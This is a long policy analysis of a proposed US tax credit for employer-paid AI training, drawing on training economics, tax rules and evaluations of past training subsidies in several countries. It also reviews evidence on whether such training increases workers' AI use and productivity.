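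Their explanation is that real labor markets are less competitive than Becker assumed. Looking for a new job takes time, and other employers can't easily see what someone has learned. A firm can therefore usually pay its trained workers less than their work is worth.

That isn't enough to make training profitable, though. A firm that earned the same margin on workers at every skill level would have no reason to make anyone more skilled. It will pay for general training only if wages rise more slowly than output as workers learn, which economists call wage compression. Let *f* be a worker's output, *w* her pay and *c* the cost of training her, all of which depend on her skill. The firm will keep training until *c*′ = *f*′ − *w*′, the point where a little more training costs as much as it adds to the firm's margin. Training until *c*′ = *f*′ would be best for the firm and worker together, but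 the firm stops sooner because it ignores *w*′, the part of the gain that goes to the worker.

There is some evidence of wage compression in the United States. In two sets of employer data that Acemoglu and Pischke cite, the productivity growth associated with training was about ten times the wage growth. These figures are employers' own ratings rather than measurements in dollars, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. The German results may not carry over well to the United States. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1998) suggests that the more regulated labor markets of Europe and Japan may lead firms there to pay for more general training than American firms do.

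Wage compression creates a second loss. A trained worker's next employer can also pay her less than she is worth, so it profits from a course it didn't buy. The British economist Arthur Pigou made a version of this argument in 1912, when he warned that firms would train too little because trained workers could leave for other employers.

### A course worth more than it costs

Suppose an AI course costs an employer $2,000, including the employee's paid time. The course makes her work worth $1,500 more in each of the next two years, then becomes useless because the tools have changed so much. The employer pays her $400 more in each of those years, so it keeps $1,100 a year while she stays. There is a 40% chance that she leaves after the first year for a company that pays her the same.

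The course is worth $3,000 in total. But the employer expects to get only $1,100 in the first year and 60% of $1,100 in the second, or $1,760 altogether, so it declines to buy the course. The employee would have gained $800, and her possible next employer would have gained $440 on average.

She could make the course worthwhile for her employer by giving up $240 in pay, and she would still be $560 better off. Such deals are hard to enforce. Once she has accepted the lower pay, her employer could give her ordinary work and call it training, and a court would struggle to tell the difference. The employer could instead make her repay the cost if she left early, but *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (Sharfuddin, 2025) notes that the law restricts such agreements. If the course cost $2,700, no deal between the two of them would work, because together they expect to gain only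 $2,560 and they can't charge a future employer for the benefit it would receive.

The AI Workforce Training Act would change the employer's decision by taking 30% off the after-tax price. The employer would treat the $2,000 course as if it cost $1,400 and buy it. At the 21% corporate rate, the government would spend a net $474 on the credit and get a course that produces $1,000 more than it costs.

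The result depends heavily on how likely she is to leave:

| Chance that she leaves after a year | What the employer expects to gain | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,090 | Buys the course | Buys the course |
| 40% | $1,760 | Declines | Buys the course |
| 80% | $1,320 | Declines | Declines |

Below the cap, the credit changes whether an employer buys a course only when the employer expects to get back between 70% and 100% of what the course costs. An employer that expects more would buy the course without the credit, and for one that expects less, the course isn't worth buying even with it.

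### How general are AI skills?

Most basic AI skills are general. Someone who has learned to give a chatbot clear instructions and check its answers can use those skills at another company. Other knowledge is specific to one firm, such as how to use its in-house assistant to search contracts, or which customer records staff may put into it.

Many courses mix general and specific training, which gives employers more reason to pay for them. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that knowing how to use a piece of software is worth more to an employee who also knows what her division is trying to do. If she leaves, she keeps the software skill but loses much of the context that made it valuable. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which the chance to provide specific training leads an employer to invest in general training as well.

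How quickly the training pays off probably matters more. The half-day session on writing prompts from the previous section cost $220 per person for employees earning $40 an hour. If it saves each of them 15 minutes a day, it pays for itself in 22 working days, and hardly anyone will have left by then. The engineer's machine learning course cost $9,000 including her wages, and at the same 15 minutes a day it would take 480 working days, or nearly two years, to pay off. She would presumably gain more than that from a long course, but a rival would also have much longer to hire her before her employer recovered the cost.

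So the argument about losing trained staff is weak for short courses and fairly good for long ones. But the cap on the credit favours short courses. A company would get back 30% of the cost of the prompt-writing session, assuming its employees' wages counted, but only 12.5% of the cost of a $20,000 program for one person.

If AI tools change so fast that a course is out of date after a year, a rival that hires the employee in the second year gains little from the training, so a subsidy has less of a loss to correct. But the employer gains less too, and may put off training until the tools change more slowly.

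Accreditation makes employers less willing to pay for training, because a recognized certificate shows other employers what a worker knows and helps her find a better job. But outside checks help the government see whether a company is really training anyone. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that if nobody can check the amount or quality of training, a firm may provide the same training it would have provided anyway and keep the subsidy. This problem is likely to be worse for in-house training, which the bill exempts from accreditation.

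### Does the tax code favor machines over people?

Some supporters of training incentives argue that the tax code treats spending on machines better than spending on people, which doesn't depend on staff leaving. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made this case for a rival training credit in *Congressman Krishnamoorthi, Senator Warner Introduce Bill to Help Workers Adapt* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2025).

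Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, made the same case to a Senate subcommittee on 29 July 2026. In *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), she noted that businesses can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. She said training gets "no comparable treatment" because of a cap of $5,250 per employee, and because training that meets minimum job requirements or prepares someone for a new role often doesn't qualify.

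This is misleading because the $5,250 limit applies to what an employee can receive tax-free, not to what the employer can deduct. *Automation, Worker Training, and Federal Tax Policy* (Guenther, 2022), a briefing for Congress, suggests that the employer's deduction is arguably already a subsidy, because companies can deduct the full cost of training in the year they pay for it. Skills usually last longer than a year, and companies normally have to spread the deduction for a lasting asset over its life.

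Palagashvili based her recommendation on Sharfuddin's policy brief, which argues that employers can't deduct training that prepares someone for a new occupation. Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower and simpler taxes, makes the same claim in *Tax Treatment of Worker Training*. Both seem to apply a rule about employees' deductions to employers. The IRS guidance that Sharfuddin quotes covers people deducting the cost of their own education. When an employer pays for a course that is taxable to the employee, the employer can generally deduct the cost as wages.

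The tax code already treats most training the same as equipment that can be written off at once. A corporation saves $1,050 in tax on either a $5,000 course or a $5,000 machine of that kind. An AI subscription is normally deductible straight away too. The credit would raise the saving on the course to $2,235 and leave the saving on the machine at $1,050. The tax code would then favour training over equipment, which might be good policy if employers buy too little training.

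Part of the complaint is fair. The bookkeeper in the earlier example would owe tax on part of her retraining, while nobody owes extra tax when a company buys software to do her old job. Sharfuddin also points out that section 127 works badly for small firms because no more than 5% of a program's benefits can go to people who own more than 5% of the business. A self-employed person with no staff can't meet that rule. H.R. 7576 would not fix either problem.

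York would rather let businesses deduct every kind of training than create new credits. In *Expensing Provisions Should Not Favor Physical Over Human Capital*, she points to the research credit as a warning because its complexity favours large companies with tax lawyers. She accepts that a subsidy beyond the deduction may be justified if employers invest too little in training, but thinks it is generally better to address the cause directly.

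A more serious version of the argument about machines is that the tax code favors them over workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. A company might replace a worker with a machine that is barely more productive, or even slightly less, because the machine is taxed less. In their model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

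When workers can choose how much to learn, taxes on wages discourage training because workers keep less of any raise it brings. Allowing for this increased the estimated gain in employment to 5.7%.

These results depend on the model, and other researchers dispute the conclusion. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument overlooks the useful work cashiers can do once a self-checkout machine takes over their old task. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that tax changes had driven excessive automation in Europe, but suggested they might have done so in the United States.

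Even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, their results are a better argument for lower taxes on wages than for this credit. They estimate that a cut in labor taxes would have cost about $46,000 per additional job, compared with $163,000 for the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s. A credit for AI training might even encourage automation, because AI software is worth more to a company whose staff know how to use it. Whether this would hurt those workers depends on whether the software helps them with their tasks or takes them over.

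### How much AI training do employers provide?

Even the number of employers using AI is uncertain. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Palagashvili notes that estimates for 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the source and definition. When the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 to ask about AI in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services, the reported share rose from 10% to 17%.

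Counting companies also gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. Using Census Bureau data from around the turn of the year, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was between 50% and 60%.

AARP, which represents older Americans, surveyed 1,019 representatives of US employers in November and December 2025. Most said their organisations were using AI and investing heavily in training for it, and ongoing AI training was common and usually mandatory. A company that makes its staff attend a course presumably expects to benefit from it, so a credit for that course would probably pay for training that would have happened anyway.

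Workers report less training. A representative New York Fed survey in November 2025 found that many workers thought AI training was important, but a significant share of employers weren't yet providing AI tools or training in how to use them (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, 2026). According to State of AI's *AI Workforce Upskilling Beyond Engineering*, a 2025 Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 13,000 people in 15 countries found that only 36% thought their AI training was enough, and 18% of regular AI users had received none. In Businessolver's *Half of all employees say they've been left to figure it out* (2026), nearly half of employees said their employers had left them to work AI out alone.

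Both accounts could be true, because a manager may count a compulsory half-hour video as training when the employees who watched it would not. Businessolver sells services to employers and has an interest in finding a problem, so its figure deserves some caution.

There is less recent evidence on which workers get AI training. Employers have long spent a disproportionate share of their training budgets on their highest-paid and best-educated staff, according to the Aspen Institute's *Worker Training Tax Credit* (2018). AI training could easily follow the same pattern, since AI use is concentrated in office work. Employers in the AARP survey also saw older workers as more resistant to training, which could become a reason not to offer it to them.

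### Is cost what stops employers?

Cost is one obstacle to training, but it doesn't seem to be the main one. HR Dive reports that budgets still constrain human resources (HR) departments, yet the share of HR professionals who called training a top priority almost doubled between 2025 and 2026. *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work*, a summary of a worker survey on a World Health Organization site, lists training costs as a barrier to learning AI, along with lack of time, fear of making mistakes, limited access to tools and weak support from employers.

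The credit would help with some of these more than others. If the wage clause covers in-house sessions, it would make staff time cheaper. But a clinic with three receptionists would still need someone at the desk, and the credit wouldn't make a temporary replacement easier to find. It also wouldn't help much at firms that don't use AI and have no plans to, which are the majority of American businesses in the Census Bureau's data.

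Some of the gaps would cost almost nothing to fix. In a 2026 Harris Poll for the staffing company Express Employment Professionals, 86% of hiring managers said AI training should be a top corporate priority, according to TechIntelPro's *Express Employment Professionals Survey* (2026). But Cascade Business News' *Eight in Ten Employees Say They Need AI Training* reports that, in the same poll, only 36% of companies gave employees a list of approved AI tools. A manager could write that list in an afternoon, so lack of money is unlikely to be why the other companies haven't provided one.

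Cost is more likely to stop employers from offering long courses, especially small firms that would struggle to replace someone who left soon after finishing one. A credit aimed at that training would have a stronger economic case than one that also covers compulsory webinars at large companies.

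## Did earlier subsidies lead employers to train more?

Past tax incentives for training seem to have produced little additional training, while some grants that companies had to apply for produced a lot. Nobody appears to have evaluated a credit quite like the one in the AI Workforce Training Act, so anyone estimating its effect has to work from programs with different rates, target groups and ways of claiming the money.

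### Measuring what would have happened anyway

A count of subsidized courses doesn't measure deadweight, so researchers estimate what participants would have done without the subsidy by studying workers or companies that missed out on it for reasons unrelated to how much training they wanted. The workers may have been slightly too young, the company may have been in the wrong county, or the grant fund may have run out of money.

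Asking employers directly is cheaper but less reliable. Training managers may not know what they would have done without the subsidy, and those who want it to continue have a reason to say it made a difference.

Studies report either how much training increased or what share of the subsidized training was additional, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose employers would provide 100 courses without a volume credit, which applies to all qualifying spending, and 120 with it. Training rises by 20%, but all 120 courses earn the credit, so only 17% of the subsidized courses are additional. The other 83% are deadweight, meaning employers would have provided them anyway. In general, if training rises by a fraction *g*, the additional share is *g* / (1 + *g*).

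A volume credit applies to all of an employer's eligible training, so even if it doubled the amount of training, half the money would pay for courses that employers would have bought anyway. A grant for a specific new project can put more of its money into additional training, because the company's existing courses don't qualify.

### The Dutch deduction for workers over 40

In January 1998 the Netherlands began letting employers deduct more from their taxable profits than they had spent on training. Every company could deduct an extra 20% of its training costs, and another 40% of the cost of training employees aged 40 or over.

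Dutch companies paid tax at 35%, so the deduction for older workers was worth 14% of the price of a course. A course priced at 100 guilders would cost a large company 58 guilders after tax if the employee was 39, and 44 guilders if she was 41. The deduction therefore cut the after-tax price by 24%, compared with 30% under H.R. 7576. But the American credit would also cover at least part of the wages paid during training, which the Dutch deduction did not, so the Dutch deduction reduced the full cost of a course by less.

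Leuven and Oosterbeek (2000), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, used the deduction's age limit to look for an effect on training. Workers aged 39 and 41 are much alike apart from the tax treatment of their training, so a sudden jump in training at 40 would probably come from the deduction. The data came from a telephone survey in late 1999 that asked people whether they had taken a work-related course in the past 12 months. The survey had an advantage over employers' records because employers had a reason to misreport the ages of the workers they trained.

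Among the 204 workers aged 39 or 41, 54.7% of the 41-year-olds had taken a course, compared with 37.7% of the 39-year-olds. Without further analysis, this gap would have made the deduction look very successful.

But the same gap would appear if employers had made 39-year-olds wait until they turned 40, or had sent an older colleague in their place. To check, Leuven and Oosterbeek used a 1994 survey that had asked the same question before the deduction existed. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of workers aged 25 to 30 taking a course rose from 38.2% to 56.7%, or 18.5 percentage points. These workers were probably too young for the deduction to affect them, so adding 18.5 points to the 1994 figures for older workers gives an estimate of the share who would have trained in 1999 without the deduction.

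| | Aged 39 | Aged 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a course, 1994 | 42.4% | 39.3% |
| Expected in 1999 without the deduction | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| Took a course, 1999 | 37.7% | 54.7% |
| Estimated effect | about −23 points | about −3 points |

On these figures, the gap arose because training fell among 39-year-olds. Training among 41-year-olds, whom the policy was supposed to help, was about what it would have been without the policy.

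The estimates imply that the deduction reduced training overall, but the evidence is weak. The result is only weakly significant even in the narrowest comparison. When the comparison includes workers up to five years either side of 40, the estimated fall among the younger group shrinks to about 9 points and is no longer statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that workers around 40 would have kept pace with workers in their twenties. The survey took place less than two years after the law changed, so some of the postponed courses might not have happened yet. In the version they published in 2004 under the same title, Leuven and Oosterbeek attribute the gap mainly to postponement and find no stimulating effect. It seems safest to conclude that the deduction shifted training around without detectably raising the total.

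H.R. 7576 has no age limit, so no employer would make a 39-year-old wait. But it would subsidize one subject and not others. A company with a fixed training budget could drop a course on sales or workplace safety and buy an AI course instead, because only the AI course would earn the credit. A study that counted only AI courses would then report an increase, although the company's staff were getting no more training than before. (Congress might still want the switch, if it thinks AI skills matter more.)

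Leuven and Oosterbeek could not evaluate the part of the Dutch law that most resembles the American bill, an extra 20% deduction that covered all workers. They had no uncovered workers to compare with, and the Netherlands had no consistent figures on training over a long enough period. They couldn't evaluate a further deduction for companies with small training budgets either, because they would have needed confidential tax files. An American credit open to every taxpaying employer from the same date would also lack a comparison group, although the IRS would have the tax returns.

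*Using Tax Deductions to Promote Lifelong Learning* (2017), a later Dutch study, examined a tax deduction that individuals could claim for their own courses. It used the tax returns of the whole population to compare people just above and below the incomes at which tax rates change, since a higher rate makes a deduction worth more. Single people on low incomes did not respond to the higher rate, but those on high incomes were about 10% more likely to use the deduction if they faced it.

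The results for couples were initially misleading because partners shifted the deduction to whichever of them would save more tax. This deduction differs considerably from an employer credit, but here too part of the apparent response came from people rearranging their claims.

### Italy's credit for digital training

The closest foreign precedent is probably Italy's Formazione 4.0, a tax credit for training employees in technologies such as data analysis, cloud computing and robotics. It covered 50% of eligible costs up to a maximum, according to Cedefop's *Training tax credit 4.0*, an entry in the EU training agency's database. That rate was for small companies. Medium-sized companies got 40% and large ones got 30%, which is also the headline rate in H.R. 7576. Wages during training were central to the Italian credit, but it is unclear how far they count under the American bill.

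Italy extended the credit to the end of 2022 and then let it lapse. Cedefop describes a separate Italian credit from 2021, worth 25% of company spending on high-level training up to €30,000. The training had to last at least six months. H.R. 7576 has no minimum length, and a six-month minimum would exclude nearly every course its sponsors mention.

Despite these similarities, Italy's experience offers little evidence of how US employers would respond, because there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much training Formazione 4.0 caused. The government has put more effort into evaluating the same plan's tax credits for machinery. *Gli incentivi in investimenti 4.0* (2024), by two Italian ministries and the Bank of Italy, describes a plan that included staff training, but estimates effects on companies' capital, sales and employment, not on training.

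The more recent *Piano Transizione 4.0* (2026) also concentrates on equipment. It covers more than 157,000 investments in physical goods, on which companies spent about €60 billion and earned nearly €22 billion in credits. Angotti, Carolla and colleagues (2024) list Formazione 4.0 among Italy's newer training measures, but they study the impact of a different one, the Fondo nuove competenze.

These results for machinery credits could be too optimistic as a guide to a training credit. Both kinds of credit are automatic and aimed at digital technology, but a company can fairly easily describe an ordinary staff meeting as digital training, whereas buying a machine leaves it with new equipment.

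### Georgia's retraining credit

Georgia has offered employers a tax credit for retraining since 1994. According to the Georgia Department of Revenue, it covers 50% of direct costs, up to $500 per employee for each approved program and $1,250 per employee per year. Employers therefore get no extra credit for spending more than $1,000 per employee on a program.

According to FindLaw's copy, the statute is meant for employees who lack the skills to do their jobs properly, or who would lose their jobs because they couldn't use new technology. That group is much narrower than the one H.R. 7576 would cover, and it fits the sponsors' argument about displacement better than the bill's own text does.

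The credit cost the state an estimated $51 million in fiscal year 2022, according to the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute's *Georgia tax breaks don't deliver*. At no more than $500 per training place, that would cover at least 102,000 places. Employers might have paid for nearly all of them without the credit, so the count doesn't show how much training the credit added.

Georgia does have a system for answering that question. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluations* explains that the state pays three universities to evaluate tax breaks chosen by the chairs of two legislative committees. The researchers estimate how much of an activity an incentive caused, then use an economic model to estimate its wider effects. For example, they concluded that a state housing credit led to 21% of the low-income homes built between 2000 and 2009, and that developers would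 have built the rest without it.

Georgia has published a comparison of 20 business incentives evaluated this way. The state's credit for creating jobs did best, with $15.49 of growth in the Georgia economy for each dollar of net cost, and a credit for manufacturers' investment did worst, with nine cents. The retraining credit isn't among the 20, or in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Economic and Community Development & Tourism* (2026), a January list of reviews that includes many of the state's other business credits. An official evaluation may exist elsewhere, but neither source has a figure for training comparable to the 21% for housing.

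Since 2025, Georgia has had to evaluate any credit or exemption that costs at least $20 million a year and is due to expire within two years. H.R. 7576 has no expiry date, so a similar federal rule would not apply to it. If Congress wants to know whether the credit works, it will have to require an evaluation in the bill or add an end date that forces one.

### Free courses and paid time off in England

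The most carefully designed test of a training subsidy for employers was the Employer Training Pilots, which ran in England from 2002 to 2006. The pilots offered free or subsidized courses to employees who had not reached Level 2, the standard expected of school leavers at 16. The courses led to a Level 2 vocational qualification or a qualification in basic skills such as literacy.

This was far more generous than a 30% credit. A Level 2 course cost about £1,000 per employee, and the government usually paid for it. Employers had to give staff 35 or 70 hours off to study, but in most areas they received compensation for the wages. A small company could get up to 150% of a basic wage for those hours, so it might make a small profit. At £5 an hour, compensation ranged from £87.50 to £525 per worker. Employers also got free advice on what training to buy.

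*Evaluation of Employer Training Pilots* (Hillage and Mitchell, 2003), the first official evaluation, found that many employers took part and that both they and their employees were very satisfied, although the pilots had more trouble reaching employers who didn't usually train. It didn't compare participants with anyone who hadn't been offered the free training. Congress could expect roughly this kind of report from the American outreach campaign.

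*Incentivising employers to train low-skilled workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2006) made that comparison using surveys of employers in eight pilot areas and in two similar areas without a pilot, Bedfordshire and Sussex. Interviewers spoke to about 23,000 eligible employers in summer 2003 and reached around two-thirds of them again a year later. In four of the pilot areas, the program began between the two rounds, so the researchers could compare the change in training there with the change in Bedfordshire and Sussex. This difference-in-differences method removes any national trend in training, provided that training would have changed in the same way in both groups of areas without the program.

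About 8% of eligible employers would have provided this kind of training without the pilots. The pilots raised that share by less than one percentage point. Abramovsky and colleagues calculated that only 10% to 15% of the subsidized training was additional, so employers would have provided at least 85% of it anyway. A separate survey of employees gave similar results.

Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero or somewhat larger than estimated. Only 41% of the employers approached for the first survey took part, and the other four pilot areas had already started by then, so the researchers had no data from before the pilots began there. But they reached the same conclusion over a longer period. *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011) found no significant effect on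 training in the first three years and again reported high deadweight.

The government expanded the scheme to all of England in April 2006, as the pilots ended. It expected to spend £268 million in the first year and £437 million in the second.

A 30% credit would presumably influence employers less than a free course with paid study time. But the English pilots subsidized training that many employers may not have wanted much. A restaurant, for example, can manage without its kitchen staff earning a school-level certificate. Employers are keener on AI training, which could make them more responsive to a lower price, or could mean that more of them would train without the credit.

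### Grants in Michigan and Portugal

Two studies of grants found much larger effects. In *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?* (1993), Harry Holzer and colleagues studied a Michigan program from the late 1980s that gave one-time grants to manufacturers that had up to 500 employees and were introducing new technology. They surveyed applicants and compared those that received a grant with those that didn't. Michigan awarded the grants first-come, first-served, so some companies missed out mainly because they applied too late.

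Companies that received a grant more than doubled their training hours per employee that year. Training fell back afterwards, but the share of output they had to scrap stayed lower for somewhat longer. This suggests that the courses were real and taught workers something useful.

Portugal used European Union money to fund training grants on a larger scale. In *Employee Training and Firm Performance* (2021), Pedro Martins followed successful and unsuccessful applicants for years before and after the grant decisions. Companies that won a grant increased both their training hours and their training spending, and little of the grant money went to training they would have paid for anyway. Their sales, employment and productivity also grew relative to those of unsuccessful applicants, generally by at least 5%.

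Comparing applicants with other applicants makes sense because all of them wanted to train people and knew about the program. But officials may pick companies that were about to grow anyway, although long records from before the decision help to reveal this. A company that fails to get a grant may also put off training it would otherwise have paid for, hoping to win a grant next time. Its training would then be unusually low, so the grant would look more effective than it was and a researcher would underestimate deadweight. The same problem arose with the Dutch 39-year-olds.

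Michigan's current grants also show that requiring an application doesn't guarantee much checking. *State labor department misspent $59.5 million in Going Pro Talent Fund* (McClallen, 2026) describes a state audit from September. Auditors found that the state had paid employers $59.5 million for training new employees that didn't lead to a credential, though the state's own rules required one. None of the files for the 33 awards they reviewed showed that local agencies had verified the trainees' eligibility. McClallen writes for a news site run by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that tends to criticize such programs, but the findings are the auditors'.

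The audit tested whether spending followed the rules. A program could pass that test while paying for training that would have happened anyway, a problem known as deadweight. Recent evaluations in Georgia and Italy don't measure deadweight either. In December 2025, for instance, Georgia's auditors recommended that the state's workforce programs track job retention, cost per participant and employer satisfaction, which are useful measures but wouldn't reveal deadweight.

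### Why did the grants do better?

The programs differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which differences matter.

| Program | What employers received | How they got it | Measured effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, workers over 40 | About 24% off the after-tax price, excluding wages | Claimed on tax return | No detectable increase |
| Italy, Formazione 4.0 | 30% to 50% of eligible costs | Claimed as a tax credit | No estimate |
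| Georgia, retraining credit | 50% of direct costs, up to $500 per program | Tax credit, after state approval of the program | No estimate |
| English pilots | Free or subsidized courses, usually with wage compensation | Joined the program | 10% to 15% of training additional |
| Michigan, 1980s | One-time grant | Applied | More than doubled for a year |
| Portugal | Grant | Applied | Clear increase, little deadweight |

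The two programs with large effects both required employers to apply for a limited pot of money. To apply, a company has to describe a project, which officials can turn down. Applying also takes effort, which puts off companies that only want a small refund on their usual courses. Under H.R. 7576, companies would get the credit for everything that qualified, without having to apply.

A company has to know about a grant before it can apply, but it could claim the AI training credit without having heard of it when it bought the course. Its accountant might spot the invoices while preparing its tax return the following spring. The credit would then subsidize training the company had bought anyway. Outreach would therefore do more good if it reached managers before they set their budgets than if it reached accountants afterwards.

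But applications can't be the whole explanation, because employers in England also had to sign up for the pilots, and little of the training there was additional. One difference is that Michigan's grants reached companies at about the time they were installing new equipment that their workers didn't yet know how to use. The English pilots chose workers by their qualifications, whether or not their employers had any use for better-qualified staff.

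Company size may also affect how employers respond to a subsidy, since large companies are more likely to have training budgets already. Michigan excluded large companies, while Italy and England paid them less. None of these studies clearly shows how much size alone matters.

Targeting can also backfire. The Dutch age limit was simple and easy to check, and employers responded by changing whom they trained and when. Another Dutch rule gave a larger deduction on the first 60,000 guilders of training, but only to companies that spent less than 250,000 guilders in total. A company just over the threshold could save 4,200 guilders in tax by slightly cutting its training budget or by reporting a smaller one. H.R. 7576 has no such thresholds, apart from the annual cap on the credit. This is an advantage of a simple credit, though that simplicity also lets so much existing training qualify.

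### How much might employers respond to this credit?

The evidence supports a wide range of answers. The table below shows four of them for a credit that cuts the after-tax price of training by 30%, ignoring the cap.

| Assumption | Increase in AI training | Share of credited training that is additional |
|---|---|---|
| Employers respond as they did to the Dutch deduction | About 0% | About 0% |
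| Response is proportional to the one in England, where courses were free | About 4% | About 4% |
| Response is as large as the one in England | About 12% | About 11% |
| Employers spend everything they save on more AI training | About 43% | About 30% |

The two English rows are based on the finding that the pilots raised the share of employers providing training by less than one percentage point from about 8%, an increase of up to about 12%. If the response is proportional to the subsidy, a 30% price cut would produce about a third of that increase. This scaling is crude because employers may hardly notice a small discount but respond strongly to a free course. It also treats the number of employers who train as a measure of how much training they provide.

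In the last row, a company keeps its after-tax training budget the same. If it used to spend $7,000 after tax on AI courses, it can now buy courses that would have cost it $10,000, which is 43% more. Training would rise further only if companies spent more of their own money on it than before. Some might, especially if the credit persuaded them to try AI training for the first time, but neither of the studies of tax deductions suggests that this is common.

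The credit seems most likely to increase training by between zero and about 12%, which would mean that employers would have provided roughly 90% or more of the credited training anyway. The 43% figure is better treated as an optimistic upper estimate. The results from Michigan and Portugal are a poor guide to H.R. 7576, which lacks the features that probably made those programs work.

All of these figures depend on the extra courses being genuine. If companies relabel other spending as AI training, claims could rise by much more than 12% with no increase in actual training.

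### Why AI training might be different

AI training may well grow quickly with or without a credit, so a simple before-and-after comparison could give a misleading picture of the credit's effect. In the Netherlands, training among workers in their late twenties rose by almost half between 1994 and 1999, although the deduction for older workers didn't apply to them. If AI training doubles over the next three years, policymakers could easily attribute the increase to whatever subsidy was in place.

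Fast growth could also change how employers respond to a credit. As more companies come to see AI training as essential, more of them will pay for it regardless of price, and more of the credit will go to training that would have happened anyway. But many companies are still deciding whether to use AI at all. They are somewhat like the Michigan manufacturers that trained more when they got help as they adopted new technology. A credit might increase training more at these companies than at a bank that already requires AI training, but H.R. 7576 offers both the same 30%.

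The courses also differ. The English pilots paid for qualifications that took dozens of hours of study, while much AI training lasts an afternoon. A discount is more likely to change decisions about long technical programs, for the reasons given in the previous section, but none of these studies measured demand for such programs.

Congress could learn more if the credit became law, even though every employer would be eligible from the same date. The three departments running the outreach campaign could start it in some randomly chosen areas several months before others, then survey employers in both sets of areas about all their training, including courses unrelated to AI. If employers in the early areas claimed more credits but trained no more people than those elsewhere, the campaign would mostly have helped them collect money for existing courses. This comparison would measure only the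 effect of hearing about the credit sooner, and it would work only if many employers in the other areas hadn't already heard about it from their accountants.

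## Does AI training help the workers who receive it?

AI training probably gets workers to use AI more. It may also make them more productive, although the evidence is limited and the effect depends a lot on what the course teaches. There is little evidence so far that it raises their pay or makes their jobs more secure, which are the benefits the Act's sponsors promise workers.

Training can get workers to use AI without making them more productive, and higher productivity doesn't guarantee better pay or job security. A clerk might take a course and start using a chatbot every day, then spend the time it saves her correcting its mistakes. If she does get through more work, her employer may keep the whole gain instead of raising her pay, and could also decide that it needs fewer clerks.

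Many experiments on AI at work, such as *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), give an AI tool to some people and not to others, so they measure the value of the tool, not the value of training. To measure the value of training, researchers have to give everyone the same tool and train only some of them. Far fewer experiments have done this.

### Using AI more

A few hours of training doubled daily AI use among participants in a British pilot, according to Google's *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle*. About 1,700 people from public and private employers took part, and their use was still high months later. Google sells AI tools, so it has an interest in this result, and some participants might have started using AI anyway, since it was spreading quickly at the time. But it's plausible that a short course gets people past their first few attempts, and Google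 found that many workers mostly wanted to be told they were allowed to use AI.

Danish data suggest the same. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. They compared similar workers in the same occupation whose employers had taken different approaches to AI.

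| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged staff to use chatbots | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% where the employer did nothing, 18% where it only encouraged staff, and 28% where it did all three.

These figures don't prove that training caused the extra use. Employers chose whether to offer training, and some may have done so because their staff were already keen to use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the pattern remained after they accounted for the companies' size, age and productivity, and for the tasks people did.

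Encouragement was associated with more AI use than training was, which slightly weakens the case for the bill. H.R. 7576 would make training cheaper, but it wouldn't prompt managers to encourage their staff, which they can do with an email.

A large trial should give a clearer answer. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to randomly divide about 10,000 employees of a large European bank into four equal groups. One group would get short AI training sessions, another would get emails encouraging them to use AI, a third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. The sessions and emails were due to run for four weeks from 18 May, and results don't seem to be out yet.

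The trial's main measure is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, and three of the investigators work for OpenAI. Message counts are a fair measure of use but weak evidence of whether the training improved anyone's work, because an employee who needs six messages to get a decent answer would count as a heavier user than a colleague who needs one.

### Productivity

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few finished experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool and varied the training. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, divided 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap into two groups for a one-day event. Everyone could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

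One group learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" that needs background and feedback, and practiced refining its answers over several rounds. Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, covering privacy, job losses and energy use. An AI model graded the responses out of 20.

The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the other group 17.3, a difference small enough to be chance. Full marks went to 77% of the thought-partner group and 62% of the other group, but the researchers chose that comparison only after seeing how many documents had reached the maximum score. In the thought-partner group, 55% never handed in a document, compared with 37% of the others. If the people who gave up were the ones who were struggling, the remaining scores would overstate how well the group did. Allowing for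 this, Farach and colleagues estimated that the training could have changed the share of perfect scores by anything from −10 to +31 percentage points.

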